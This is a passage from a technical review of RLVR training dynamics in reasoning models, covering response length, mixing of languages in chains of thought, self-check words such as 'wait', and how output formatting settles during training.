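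The team concluded that the model improved mainly because its responses got longer. The experiment can't establish this, because moving the weights also changes whatever else the model learned along that direction. Length and reward both rose during the run, so we would expect a direction that separates early versions from late ones to affect both. But the experiment shows that moving the weights along a single direction can change average length by thousands of tokens. If the same direction also improves reasoning on hard problems, training will move the model along it, and responses to solved problems may get longer too. Measuring length separately for easy and hard problems would show whether they do.

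Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, study the structure of the change in each weight matrix. They build on earlier findings that the largest rank-1 component of the change carries most of the improvement in reasoning. For an input $x$, this component adds

$$\Delta W^{(1)}x=\sigma_1u_1\,(v_1\cdot x)$$

to the layer's output. Here $\sigma_1$ is the component's size, and $u_1$ and $v_1$ are fixed directions. The output always moves along the same line, and the input affects only how far it moves and which way. If easy and hard problems have similar values of $v_1\cdot x$, the layer changes its output in the same way for both. If the value is close to zero on easy problems, a change learned on hard ones will hardly affect them.

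In one experiment, Ye and colleagues kept only the rank-1 component of the update after every ten training steps. The model earned much less reward on its training problems but did only slightly worse on test problems. However, the component is a small part of the full update, and they had to scale it up to the full update's size for it to have an effect. The remaining components also matter, since using only the rank-1 component in a 32-billion-parameter model lowered its score on an instruction-following test from 53.4% to 46.7%.

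The results from Ye and colleagues make it plausible that a change learned on hard problems also affects easy ones. But they did not measure response length, so their results don't show that increases in length carry over in this way. Adding only the rank-1 component to the original model and measuring the length of its responses to already solved problems would test this directly.

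## Why do models mix languages in their reasoning?

R1-Zero's reward had no term for language, and the model sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of thought. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the mixing to the base model, which had learned from text in several languages, especially English and Chinese. A program that checks only the final answer gives a correct response the same score in any language, so training on that score can favour a language only if reasoning in it produces more correct answers.

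Language mixing can mean reasoning almost entirely in a language other than the prompt's, or switching back and forth within a response. There is good evidence that reward drives complete changes of language, but weaker evidence that it drives brief switches.

### How often models switch

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, counted switches between Chinese and English in responses to MATH500, ignoring formulas. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba, switched at least once on 77.4% of the problems when they were in Chinese, with an average of 7.2 switches per problem, but on only 0.6% when the same problems were in English. Most switches were brief, since only 4.3% of the tokens in its responses to the Chinese problems were in English.

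The results for eight models on the Chinese problems were as follows.

| Model | Main training | Problems with a switch | Tokens per switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Pretraining only | 14.8% | 668 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Worked examples and human feedback | 8.8% | 1,987 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | RLVR | 77.4% | 217 |
| QwQ-32B | RLVR | 29.2% | 586 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | Pretraining only | 32.2% | 191 |
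| DeepSeek-V3 | Worked examples and human feedback | 8.4% | 3,575 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RLVR | 10.9% | 7,049 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Worked examples and RLVR | 27.1% | 688 |

Li and colleagues identify RLVR as the training stage that triggers language mixing. A comparison of two Qwen models supports this, since QwQ-32B-Preview switched languages more often than the instruction-tuned model. Longer responses can't explain the difference, because QwQ-32B-Preview also switched about nine times as often per token.

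The DeepSeek models fit this pattern less well. R1-Zero should be the clearest test, because DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning directly from V3-Base, but R1-Zero mixed languages less than V3-Base did. Li and colleagues disregard V3-Base because its output often rambled off topic. R1-Zero also mixed languages less than R1, although DeepSeek had given R1 an extra reward for keeping to one language. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because they always took the most probable next token instead of sampling. They call their claim about RLVR preliminary because the models differ in more than one stage of training.

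### How English takes over a training run

Suppose a share $e$ of the responses to a Ukrainian problem reason in English. These responses are correct with probability $p_E$, and those that reason in Ukrainian are correct with probability $p_U$. Under the covariance rule, the share of English changes at a rate proportional to

$$e(1-e)(p_E-p_U)$$

If both languages work equally well, the reward has no systematic effect on the choice between them. If English works better, its share, $e$, follows an S-shaped curve. When the accuracy gap between the languages is constant, growing from 1% to 10% takes about as long as growing from 10% to 50%, so English can spread for a long time before anyone notices and then seem to take over suddenly. If the model never tries English, $e$ is zero and English can't spread.

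*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) describes one such takeover. The researchers translated GSM8K into five languages and trained small models on each translation with GRPO, rewarding correct answers. When they trained Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Ukrainian problems, the share of Ukrainian words in its reasoning fell steeply between steps 100 and 250, and English replaced them. Accuracy rose sharply over the same steps. The researchers call this "cross-lingual collapse".

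It did not happen with every model and language. The table gives the share of English words and the accuracy on translated GSM8K test problems before and after training. OLMo-2-1B was trained mainly on English text.

| Model and prompt language | English words before | English words after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Ukrainian | 16.0% | 96.8% | 53.8% | 70.9% |
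| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Thai | 9.4% | 89.9% | 36.6% | 68.3% |
| OLMo-2-1B, Chinese | 7.1% | 80.8% | 25.5% | 59.8% |
| Llama, Chinese | 8.8% | 8.3% | 62.0% | 69.4% |
| Llama, Thai | 6.1% | 16.6% | 58.3% | 74.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Ukrainian | 0.7% | 0.5% | 34.8% | 39.7% |

The models that switched to English gained 17 to 34 percentage points in accuracy. Much of this gain seems to come from their existing ability in English. Training Llama on Ukrainian problems raised its accuracy by 17.1 points on the Ukrainian versions but only 0.6 points on the English ones. Llama also gained 16.3 points on Thai problems while still reasoning mostly in Thai, so a large gain doesn't require switching.

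Qwen2.5-1.5B would have solved many more Ukrainian problems by switching to English. After training, it solved 75.4% of the problems in English but only 39.7% in Ukrainian. It may have kept to Ukrainian because it used almost no English on these problems before training, so there was little English reasoning to reinforce. The word counts are only a rough measure of switching, though, because they include English labels and technical terms in responses that are otherwise in the prompt's language.

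Harder training problems can also make a model switch languages. Qwen2.5-1.5B still reasoned in Korean after 2,000 training steps on Korean grade-school problems. With harder problems added to the training set, Korean fell from 94.0% to 14.5% of the words in its reasoning on GSM8K. On the harder MATH500 problems, Korean fell from 86.5% to 2.1%, and accuracy rose from 27.1% to 46.7%. Some of that gain may come from practice on harder mathematics. But when the model instead learned by imitating Korean solutions, adding the same harder problems raised accuracy by only about seven points, and the model kept reasoning in Korean.

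### What it costs to keep to one language

To reduce mixing in R1, DeepSeek added the share of words in the target language to the reward. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that this language-consistency reward caused a "slight degradation" in performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer reasoning they can read.

The loss could mean that mixing helped the model reason, but the reward may also have contributed. Leaving format aside, a wrong answer with reasoning entirely in the target language scores 1, the same as a correct answer with reasoning entirely in another language. If every response in a group is correct, GRPO turns even tiny differences in the share of the target language into full-sized advantages, as it does with a length penalty.

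*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* tests four other ways to keep Llama reasoning in Ukrainian. Two add a bonus to the reward. In one, the bonus is 0.5 times the fraction of words that are Ukrainian, and in the other it is a flat 0.5 if at least half the words are Ukrainian. The third method replaces any response that is at least half English with a new sample. The fourth restricts sampling to the most probable next tokens that together account for 80% of the probability, which makes unexpected switches to English rarer.

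| Training on Ukrainian GSM8K | Accuracy | Ukrainian words |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct answers only | 70.9% | 0.3% |
| Reward for share of Ukrainian | 62.5% | 81.6% |
| Bonus for mostly Ukrainian | 62.1% | 85.0% |
| English responses discarded | 63.8% | 88.0% |
| Less varied sampling | 64.2% | 81.9% |

Discarding English responses is the most informative test because it adds no language reward that could conflict with the reward for correct answers. Under this restriction, the model's accuracy rose 10.0 points from 53.8%, compared with 17.1 points when it could switch to English. English therefore accounts for roughly 40% of the gain in this run. The lower accuracy without English is good evidence that the reward for correct answers drove the switch.

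The loss in accuracy is usually smaller in a much larger comparison. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) trained nine models of up to eight billion parameters on problems in 11 languages. They rewarded some copies for reasoning in English and others for reasoning in the language of the prompt. The language reward was worth half as much as a correct answer, and only correct responses could earn it.

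Under both rewards, copies trained in one language used the rewarded language in over 90% of their responses to prompts in the training language. The copies that reasoned in English were more accurate by an average of 1.3 to 4.1 percentage points, depending on the model. The advantage was larger for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than for French, Chinese, Japanese or German. For one small model, Google's gemma-3-1b-it, the advantage exceeded 10 points in several languages on easier mathematics.

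In a few cases, the model kept reasoning in the prompt's language despite the reward for English. Its accuracy was close to that of copies rewarded for using the prompt's language, so the advantage depended on reasoning in English and not just on training with the English reward.

### Do brief switches help?

Reasoning in a stronger language can improve accuracy, but that doesn't explain why QwQ-32B-Preview switches languages several times in one response. Li and colleagues found four common switching patterns.

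- The model uses an English phrase that is shorter or more precise. The English word "undefined", for instance, is one token, while either of the usual Chinese translations takes two and is more ambiguous.
- It uses English for technical terms.
- It writes stock phrases such as "wait a minute" and "Final Answer" in English.
- It changes language completely when it gets stuck, and often still fails to solve the problem.

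To test whether switching helps, Li and colleagues prevented the model from choosing tokens in one of the two languages. Restricting it to Chinese on the Chinese version of MATH500 lowered accuracy by 5.6 percentage points, or 28 of the 500 problems ($p=0.0017$). But the same restriction improved accuracy on Gaokao Cloze, a set of 118 fill-in-the-blank questions from Chinese university entrance exams. They think the model is better at these questions in Chinese but switches to English anyway.

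Blocking tokens could also lower accuracy by forcing the model into unusual wording, as the researchers acknowledge. A useful control would block an equally common set of Chinese words and measure the drop in accuracy. The improvement on Gaokao Cloze suggests that blocking doesn't always do much harm, so at least part of the drop on MATH500 probably comes from losing English.

The researchers also compared complete solutions with and without a language switch at a single point, for 2,670 points in the Gaokao responses. At some of these points, they forced a switch that the model would not have made. The switch did not affect whether the answer was correct in 76% of cases, turned a wrong answer into a correct one in 14%, and did the opposite in 10%. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, because changing almost any word can alter the rest of a response. If most switches don't affect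 the answer, they are more likely to be side effects than habits that the reward has selected individually.

Li and colleagues then trained a probe, a small neural network that takes the model's internal activity as input, to predict whether a language switch would help. Using the probe to block or force switches raised accuracy by an average of 1.62 percentage points on MATH500 and 2.92 on Gaokao Cloze. These gains are weak evidence that the model switches languages strategically, because each test used about a fifth of the problems. On Gaokao Cloze, the average gain is less than one question out of roughly 24. On AIME 2024, a probe trained on Gaokao Cloze added one correct answer out of 30, and a probe trained on MATH500 added none.

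Ye, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *x1*, trained models to choose a language for each question. They generated reasoning in English and in one other language, then fine-tuned each model on the reasoning that produced the better answer. On MGSM, a set of grade-school problems in several languages, accuracy rose by about one percentage point for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B and by half a point for Qwen3-32B. It rose by 11.8 points for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which started at only 40.4%.

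Ye and colleagues also looked at responses in which the trained model kept the same main language as before. They calculated the net benefit as the share of questions newly answered correctly minus the share newly answered wrong. On MGSM, it was 0.26% for responses with more mixing than before and 0.21% for those with less, a difference of about one question in 2,000. On a multilingual version of AIME, the figures were 0.85% and 0.11%. The researchers did not control the amount of mixing, so another change in the responses could explain either difference. The models also learned from selected examples rather than through RLVR.

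### Mixing as a side effect

Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, studied mixing across 15 languages. They identified the language of each line and calculated the entropy of the resulting mix:

$$H=-\sum_{l}p_l\log p_l$$

Here $p_l$ is the share of lines in language $l$. This measures how the lines are spread across languages, unlike the entropy of next-token choices that other studies track during training. The measure is zero when all the lines are in one language, even if that language isn't the prompt's, so it doesn't detect a complete switch to English.

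Models generally mixed languages more on harder problems. For the 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1, average entropy rose from 0.11 on elementary mathematics to 0.32 at high-school level and 0.39 at college level. Mixing was most common when the prompt was in neither English nor Chinese. Final answers matched the prompt's language more often than the reasoning did, which fits the idea that training constrains the answer much more than the reasoning.

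According to Wang and colleagues, *Logic-RL* (2025) found that responses without language mixing were more accurate on logic puzzles. Li and colleagues object that this result comes from a smaller model and a single set of puzzles. Difficulty could also distort the comparison, as it can in comparisons of long and short responses.

Training a model to imitate another model's outputs can also increase language mixing, even without any reward. Wang and colleagues compared three distilled DeepSeek models with the models they were built from. On logic puzzles, average language entropy rose from 0.10 to 0.18 for the model with 14 billion parameters, from 0.17 to 0.26 for the one with 32 billion, and from 0.07 to 0.23 for the one with 70 billion. Wang and colleagues suspect that the training examples were mostly in English and Chinese, but DeepSeek has not published the proportions.

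They also looked for a cause inside the models using the logit lens, which converts each layer's activity into the token that layer would predict. With Hindi prompts, the 70-billion-parameter model's intermediate layers favoured words in the Latin alphabet, and Hindi script appeared only in the final layers. As puzzles got harder, Latin script became more common in both the layers and the written reasoning. English may therefore be the default from pretraining, and it may appear in the reasoning when training does little to keep the output in Hindi. The correlation between the layers and the written text is limited evidence for this, because both change with difficulty and there are only seven difficulty levels.

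Wang and colleagues also tested the effect of language choice separately from that of switching, by restricting which scripts the models could use while reasoning about these puzzles. For Hindi prompts, allowing only Latin script raised accuracy by 44% to 115% relative to unrestricted reasoning. Allowing both Latin and Chinese script did no better than allowing one of them. For English, French and Chinese prompts, keeping to the prompt's own script worked about as well as no restriction. On these puzzles, the models benefited from using a language they reasoned well in, with no sign of a further benefit from switching between languages.

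### Mixing when accuracy is flat

None of these studies tracks mixing step by step through a long accuracy plateau. Dobler and colleagues stopped training after 500 steps and compared the finished models. Li and colleagues come closest, using seven saved versions of a small distilled DeepSeek model from one of the *Tina* training runs. They scored responses to English MATH500 problems and recorded whether each one switched language.

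| Training step | Average score | Responses with a switch | Score with a switch | Score without a switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.320 | 25.0% | 0.438 | 0.281 |
| 400 | 0.477 | 65.6% | 0.524 | 0.386 |
| 600 | 0.555 | 57.8% | 0.662 | 0.407 |
| 800 | 0.617 | 73.4% | 0.681 | 0.441 |
| 1,200 | 0.562 | 85.9% | 0.555 | 0.611 |
| 1,800 | 0.688 | 100% | 0.688 | None |
| 2,400 | 0.688 | 100% | 0.688 | None |

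Li and colleagues conclude that GRPO reinforced language switching because responses with a switch consistently scored higher. Those responses did score higher up to step 800, but not at step 1,200. The percentages are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests 64 responses per version of the model. If so, only nine responses at step 1,200 had no switch, which is too few for a reliable comparison.

The score was the same at steps 1,800 and 2,400, but by then every response contained a switch, so the score was at its maximum and could not show whether mixing was still increasing. Counting switches per thousand tokens would show this. Once every response contains a switch, the reward can no longer reinforce responses with a switch over responses without one, although it could still reinforce more or fewer switches.

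The high percentages also need checking. In the main comparison by Li and colleagues, two larger distilled DeepSeek models never switched languages on English problems, while this small one eventually switched languages on all of them. Reading some of the passages the program counted as switches would show whether they contain Chinese.

*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* reports one run in which accuracy and the amount of language mixing both barely changed. Between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of training Qwen2.5-1.5B on Korean grade-school problems, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 42.3% to 43.1%, and the share of Korean words fell from 94.3% to 94.0%. These are only two points in one run, but they show that mixing doesn't have to keep growing when accuracy stalls.

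### Legibility

Reasoning can be easy to follow and still be in the wrong language for the user. A chain of thought entirely in English may be clear to a developer but useless to a Ukrainian student who wants to learn how to solve the problem. *DeepSeek-R1* lists poor readability and language mixing as separate faults of R1-Zero and does not link either to an accuracy plateau.

DeepSeek's language-consistency reward directly addresses only language mixing, so nonsense written entirely in English words would earn the full language reward on an English problem. To make R1's output more readable, DeepSeek also fine-tuned the model on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning before the first stage of reinforcement learning. In the second stage, DeepSeek made sampling less random because more random sampling produced incoherent text.

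Readable reasoning can also help people check how a model reached its answer, but a model can reach the rewarded answer without it. In the run on a single training problem, the model's reasoning on that problem turned into multilingual gibberish while it still reached the rewarded answer. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* suggests letting a model reason internally in any language and then write a short explanation in the user's language. This would help the user follow the solution, but an auditor would still need to check that the explanation matches the reasoning that produced the answer.

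## Do the added self-checks correct anything?

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "let me verify" partway through a solution, go over a calculation again and then carry on. These checks can increase reward if they sometimes turn a wrong answer into a right one. If they nearly always repeat an answer the model already had, something else must explain why checking increases during training.

### Reflection words in R1-Zero's training

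*DeepSeek-R1* reports a five- to sevenfold rise in R1-Zero's use of ten reflection words, but this is based on raw counts, and responses also got much longer. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026), a study of where reasoning models get the word "wait", uses a rate per thousand tokens instead. Adjusting for length could remove the whole increase. In the MATH responses that Liu and colleagues measured, R1-Zero's were about eight times as long as its base model's. If responses grew by a similar factor where DeepSeek counted the words, the ten words together became no more common per thousand tokens.

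R1-Zero hardly used the word "wait" early in the run and used it more later, but it had probably mastered the easier MATH problems before the word became common. The late spike in "wait" came around the same time as a jump in accuracy, but also around the time the token limit doubled, which gave the model more room both to finish its answers and to write "wait". DeepSeek's published example of an "aha moment" breaks off before the final answer, so it doesn't show whether going back over the earlier steps helped.

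### Reflection in base models

Models write such phrases before any reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues gave 500 MATH questions to R1-Zero's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and found a fair number of self-reflections in its responses. In one response, the model writes "Aha!" when it finds a useful identity. In another, about Pascal's triangle, it writes "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again."

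Nearly all the other base models that Liu and colleagues tested did the same, so reinforcement learning had an existing behaviour to amplify. Qwen2.5 models often used "check again" and "double-check", while Llama models often used "think again". The researchers suspect that these differences come from the pretraining text.

Liu and colleagues tested whether reflection went with better answers. They took the questions on which R1-Zero reflected at least once in eight attempts, sampled 100 responses to each, and compared the accuracy of responses with and without reflection. On nearly half the questions, responses with reflection were no more accurate, which is roughly what we would expect if reflection and accuracy were unrelated.

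But a model may reflect because an attempt is already going badly, which would make reflection look less useful than it is. Some comparisons may also be noisy. If 90 of the 100 responses reflect, the accuracy of the other ten has a standard error of up to 16 percentage points. Liu and colleagues add that reflection could still help a model explore during training, which their test doesn't measure.

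### Corrections, confirmations and spoiled answers

A more direct method is to compare the model's answer before and after each check. The check may confirm a right answer, correct a wrong one, or replace a right one with a wrong one. It may also keep a wrong answer or replace it with another wrong one, which leaves the reward unchanged.

Let $a$ be the accuracy of the model's first answer. Let $c$ be the chance that checking turns a wrong first answer into a right final one, and $s$ the chance that it does the opposite. Checking then changes accuracy by

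$$\Delta=(1-a)\,c-a\,s$$

Suppose checking fixes 20% of wrong answers ($c$) and spoils 2% of right ones ($s$). If the first answer is right half the time, checking raises accuracy by 9 percentage points. If the first answer is right 95% of the time, the same checking lowers accuracy by about 1 point, because there are few wrong answers to fix and many right ones to spoil. A model that checked mainly when its first answer was doubtful would do better.

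*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured these changes in eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks, using 3,427 responses per model. A language model read each chain of thought and marked every line that gave a candidate answer to the whole problem. Human reviewers agreed with about 94% of 426 sampled marks. The researchers treated the text between one candidate answer and the next as a reflection, and a program graded each answer right or wrong.

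Over 90% of reflections did not change the answer. In most cases, fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The averages over the five benchmarks for six of the models were as follows:

| Model | First answer correct | Final answer correct | Tokens up to first answer | Tokens after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5% | 64.4% | 5,061 | 894 |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 78.8% | 81.2% | 8,692 | 2,240 |
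| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% | 82.4% | 3,763 | 1,005 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 7,918 | 3,305 |
| Magistral-Small-2506 | 82.0% | 85.0% | 9,465 | 6,477 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 7,189 | 3,114 |

The 2% figure understates how much checking helps, because most checks follow an answer that is already right and many responses contain several checks. As a share of wrong first answers, the net improvement is much larger. Qwen3-8B's first answer was wrong 18.8% of the time, and its accuracy then rose by 3.5 points, so checking fixed a net 19% of its mistakes. Across all eight models, this share ranged from about 7% to 19%.

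In three of the 40 combinations of model and benchmark, checking made the final answers less accurate than the first ones. On AMC, for example, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B fell from 92.8% to 90.7%.

The models also checked more on easier problems. DeepSeek-R1-0528 gave an average of 6.3 candidate answers per response on MATH500 and 3.7 on the harder AIME 2024. If each answer after the first counts as a check, 100 MATH500 responses contain about 530 checks, with a net gain of 3.2 correct answers. Such frequent checking when there are few errors to fix is consistent with the idea that reflection words spread from hard problems to ones the model already solves.

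Kang and colleagues also removed the checks by stopping Qwen3-8B's reasoning at its first candidate answer. Average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, and the model used 30% fewer tokens. This is good evidence that the later checks increased the reward somewhat, because the problems and the model stayed the same. A reward for correct answers does not penalize extra tokens, so training can maintain the habit of checking even if it rarely changes an answer.

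### Better first answers after reinforcement learning

Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after reinforcement learning and found that most of the accuracy gain came from better first answers. If the models had learned to correct themselves, the gap between first and final accuracy would have widened noticeably. In the 7-billion-parameter model, better first answers added 7.7 percentage points and later reflections added 0.1. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the figures were 4.6 and 0.3.

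But this method counts only what happens after a complete answer. If a model corrects an arithmetic slip halfway through its first attempt, the benefit appears as a better first answer. The results therefore show that reinforcement learning barely improved the rechecking of finished answers, but they don't show how much earlier checks helped. Both models had also learned by imitation to write long chains of thought, so the results don't show how the habit develops in a run like R1-Zero's.

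Training on successful corrections didn't help either. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on reasoning from Qwen3-8B, varying the share of examples with a correction from 0% to 100%. The chance that a wrong answer was followed by a right one stayed between about 4% and 6% at every setting.

### Countdown rewards checking

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest evidence that checking earns reward in language models, in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B with PPO for 250 steps on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle with a target number. Both models started with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama only about 30%. Qwen's improvement coincided with more verification and backtracking (abandoning an approach that isn't working). Llama showed little of either.

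The researchers then tried to give Llama these habits before reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned it on Countdown attempts by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that included backtracking, alone or with other strategies. After reinforcement learning, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen's results. Attempts that ended in wrong answers worked just as well, so Llama wasn't simply copying correct solutions.

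Extra length alone didn't help. Llama stayed at about 30–35% when the examples had an empty chain of thought or one filled with placeholder tokens to the same length. In the model that had learned all four strategies in the study, reinforcement learning made verification and backtracking more common, but made working backwards from the target and setting subgoals less common. A loss that only favoured longer text would not explain this difference.

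The experiments lack a control set of direct attempts with no backtracking, which would show how much of Llama's gain came from practice with the puzzle. Every set of examples with real reasoning included backtracking, and the placeholder examples contained no arithmetic.

Countdown also suits this kind of reasoning unusually well. A model needs only one multiplication to tell that 8 × 35 overshoots the target, and it can then try another combination. On an olympiad problem, checking a solution may be almost as hard as finding it.

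### Why sampling temperature matters

Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, studied self-checking in models small enough that the researchers could measure every error. They trained transformers (the type of network behind most language models) with 1, 4 and 16 million parameters to multiply integers and solve Sudoku puzzles. After each step, the model could label its work correct or incorrect, and it retried any step it labeled incorrect.

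Let $\mu$ be the chance that a proposed step is right, $e_-$ the chance that the model rejects a right step, and $e_+$ the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The share of accepted steps that are right is

$$\tilde\mu=\frac{\mu(1-e_-)}{\mu(1-e_-)+(1-\mu)e_+}$$

This is higher than $\mu$ whenever $e_-+e_+<1$, so even a poor checker improves accuracy if the model can retry indefinitely. The denominator is the chance of accepting a step, so the model retries more when it is lower. With $\mu=0.8$ and both error rates at 0.1, checking raises the accuracy of each step from 80% to 97% and takes about 1.35 attempts on average. If $e_-$ rises to 0.4, accuracy is still 96%, but each step takes an average of two attempts.

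In one experiment, Yu, Xia and colleagues let the 4-million-parameter model skip its checks and trained it on multiplication with GRPO, rewarding only correct final answers. Checking became frequent, especially on harder problems, when they sampled training responses at a temperature of 1.25, but it stayed rare at a temperature of 1.

Temperature controls how random sampling is, and a value above 1 makes unlikely tokens more likely. If a model gives one of two options a 1% chance, a temperature of 1.25 raises that chance to about 2.5%. The models initially tended to skip checks, so a higher temperature would have produced more responses with a check, whose rewards could be compared with those of responses without one.

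More random sampling also makes checks more useful, because it produces more mistakes to catch and makes a retry more likely to differ from the rejected step. Suppose the model gives a wrong step a 95% chance and the only alternative 5%. At a temperature of 1, a retry will usually repeat the mistake. Raising the temperature to 1.25 increases the chance of choosing the alternative to about 9%. Some of the checking learned this way may only repair mistakes caused by the random sampling, and would be less useful at a lower temperature.

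Yu, Xia and colleagues also controlled the quality of the checks by replacing the model's verdicts with those of an expert program and adding errors at fixed rates, with $e_+$ at 0.1 in both runs. When the checker rejected 10% of right steps, the model was checking 59.8% of its steps after 25 passes through the training data. When it rejected 40%, checking fell to 0.0%. The reward and the loss were the same in both runs, so this is the clearest evidence that reward can increase or decrease checking. According to the theory, even the worse checker would help with unlimited retries, but training allowed only a limited number of steps.

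Checking more often did not always make the checks more accurate. After GRPO, the models generally rejected fewer right steps (a lower $e_-$) but accepted more wrong ones (a higher $e_+$). In 20 of the 25 cases where $e_-$ fell by more than five percentage points, $e_+$ rose. Yu, Xia and colleagues conclude that the models had mostly become more lenient. They also caution that results from such small models may not carry over to language models.

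### What keyword counts leave out

A keyword count overstates how much a model corrects itself because it includes checks that only repeat an answer along with those that correct one. The count may also depend on a single word. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) searched for 17 terms, including "recheck" and "think again", but "wait" accounted for about 97.2% of the reflections it detected in DeepSeek-R1's output. Liu and colleagues left "wait" off their list because it produced many false positives, so the two lists count largely different things, although both are meant to measure reflection.

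Other lists include words with even looser links to checking. *SRPO* (2025), a report on training with mathematics and programming problems, describes a gradual rise in reflection, correction and backtracking. The words it counts include "but" and "maybe", which are common in reasoning that never revisits a step. The researchers interpret the rise as an adaptation to the reward, but word frequencies can't show that without a measure of how often the answers changed.

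Keyword counts can also miss checks. Gandhi and colleagues found that, late in training on Countdown, Qwen stopped commenting on failed attempts and tried one combination after another until it found the answer. *Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a model used Python code to verify results more often in its second stage of training, while words such as "re-check" became relatively less common. A drop in such words may mean that the model checks its work in another way.

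Duo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeRLVR*, found that words such as "but", "however" and "wait" can become less common while a model gets better. They first trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to judge whether solutions were correct, then to solve problems with an ordinary reward for correct answers. During the second stage, these words became rarer both in total and as a share of the text. The final model averaged 79.8% on five mathematics benchmarks with about 14,800 tokens per response. A model trained only to solve problems, for the same total number of steps, averaged 76.1% with 23,400.

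Duo and colleagues suggest that the model had moved its checking into an internal decision process, but they counted words and did not measure how often checks changed an answer. The judging stage may also have taught the model a terser style, because it used short, clean solutions without the long reasoning that preceded them. In either case, accuracy rose without more visible checking.

### Reward or habit

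The evidence that reward made checking grow is strongest in the Countdown and multiplication experiments. The models in those experiments made many mistakes, could often detect them, and could then try something else. When Yu, Xia and colleagues made the checks less reliable, the model stopped using them.

Most of the checking by strong reasoning models on MATH500 looks like habit. Their first answers are usually right, and hundreds of checks produce only a few net corrections. Rewards on harder problems may sustain the habit. On OlympiadBench, for instance, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 72.7% on first answers to 80.3% on final ones, though some of that gain may come from finishing or reformatting an incomplete answer.

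It remains uncertain why self-checks increased in R1-Zero, because DeepSeek counted words and not changed answers. Early in the run, most AIME answers were wrong, so there were many mistakes for a check to catch. Later there were fewer, so each additional check was less likely to earn reward. The late growth in "wait" is therefore more likely to be habit than any early growth in checking was, unless the higher token limit let the model correct answers on problems where it had previously run out of tokens. It would help to stop several saved versions of the model at their first complete answer and compare that accuracy with their final accuracy. If checking had become more useful, the gap would have widened as the number of checks grew.

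## Why does formatting shift or settle on one pattern?

Some rewards require a particular format, such as a box around the final answer or tags around the reasoning. They usually don't depend on other features, such as headings, the balance of prose and symbols, or whether the model works in sentences or code. A required format spreads because it is rewarded, but it is less clear why a model that starts with several ways of writing solutions often ends up with one.

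### Formats that earn reward

Under the covariance rule, the share $q$ of responses with a feature rises at a rate proportional to $q(1-q)$ times the difference in average reward between responses with and without it. If developers add a separate reward of 1 for correct format, and the format doesn't affect accuracy, that difference is 1. For a style that raises accuracy from 40% to 60%, the difference is 0.2, so the required format spreads five times as fast from the same starting share.

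A format reward should often saturate before accuracy does. Once every response in a group follows the format, the reward adds the same amount to each score and cancels out when the responses are compared. It affects training again only when a response breaks the format.

Saturation comes late if the model hardly ever produces the format at first, because $q(1-q)$ is then close to zero, or if many responses hit the token limit before the boxed answer. In most of the *Tina* runs, the format reward peaked or became unstable while accuracy only drifted.

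When a model learns to box its answers affects how to read its accuracy curve, because many checkers accept only boxed answers. Suppose a model works out the right answer 60% of the time but boxes only 70% of its answers, regardless of whether they are right. It scores 42%, and its score can rise to 60% without any improvement in reasoning. If the model starts boxing every answer early in training, later gains must have another cause.

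### Three known formats

Researchers usually can't trace a model's formats to their origin, because developers rarely publish their pretraining data. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Echo Chamber* by pretraining their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters. They trained most of the models on general mathematical text and code, plus one or more sets of worked problems with recognisable formats.

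- TinyGSM has 12.3 million grade-school problems, and every solution is a Python function with the same name.
- OpenMathInstruct1 has 1.8 million problems, with solutions in code between special tags.
- OpenMathInstruct2 has 14 million problems, with solutions in prose and a boxed answer.

The researchers then trained the models on GSM8K, mostly with PPO, and rewarded only correct answers. They identified each response's format from the function name or the tags, and classified responses that had neither as prose.

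A 150-million-parameter model that had learned from all three datasets switched almost entirely to TinyGSM's format within its first pass through the training problems, which was also when its accuracy rose the most. Majority-vote accuracy over 64 responses rose by about five percentage points, but pass@64 fell slightly towards the end, which suggests that the model had stopped producing some useful alternatives.

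The format that took over depended on the pretraining mix and the size of the model.

| Parameters | Worked problems in pretraining | Winning format | Most accurate at the start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | All three sets | TinyGSM code | Yes |
| 150 million | TinyGSM, OpenMathInstruct1 four times | TinyGSM code | Yes |
| 150 million | TinyGSM, OpenMathInstruct1 eight times | OpenMathInstruct1 code | No |
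| 1 billion | All three sets | Prose | No |
| 1 billion | TinyGSM, OpenMathInstruct2 | Prose | No |

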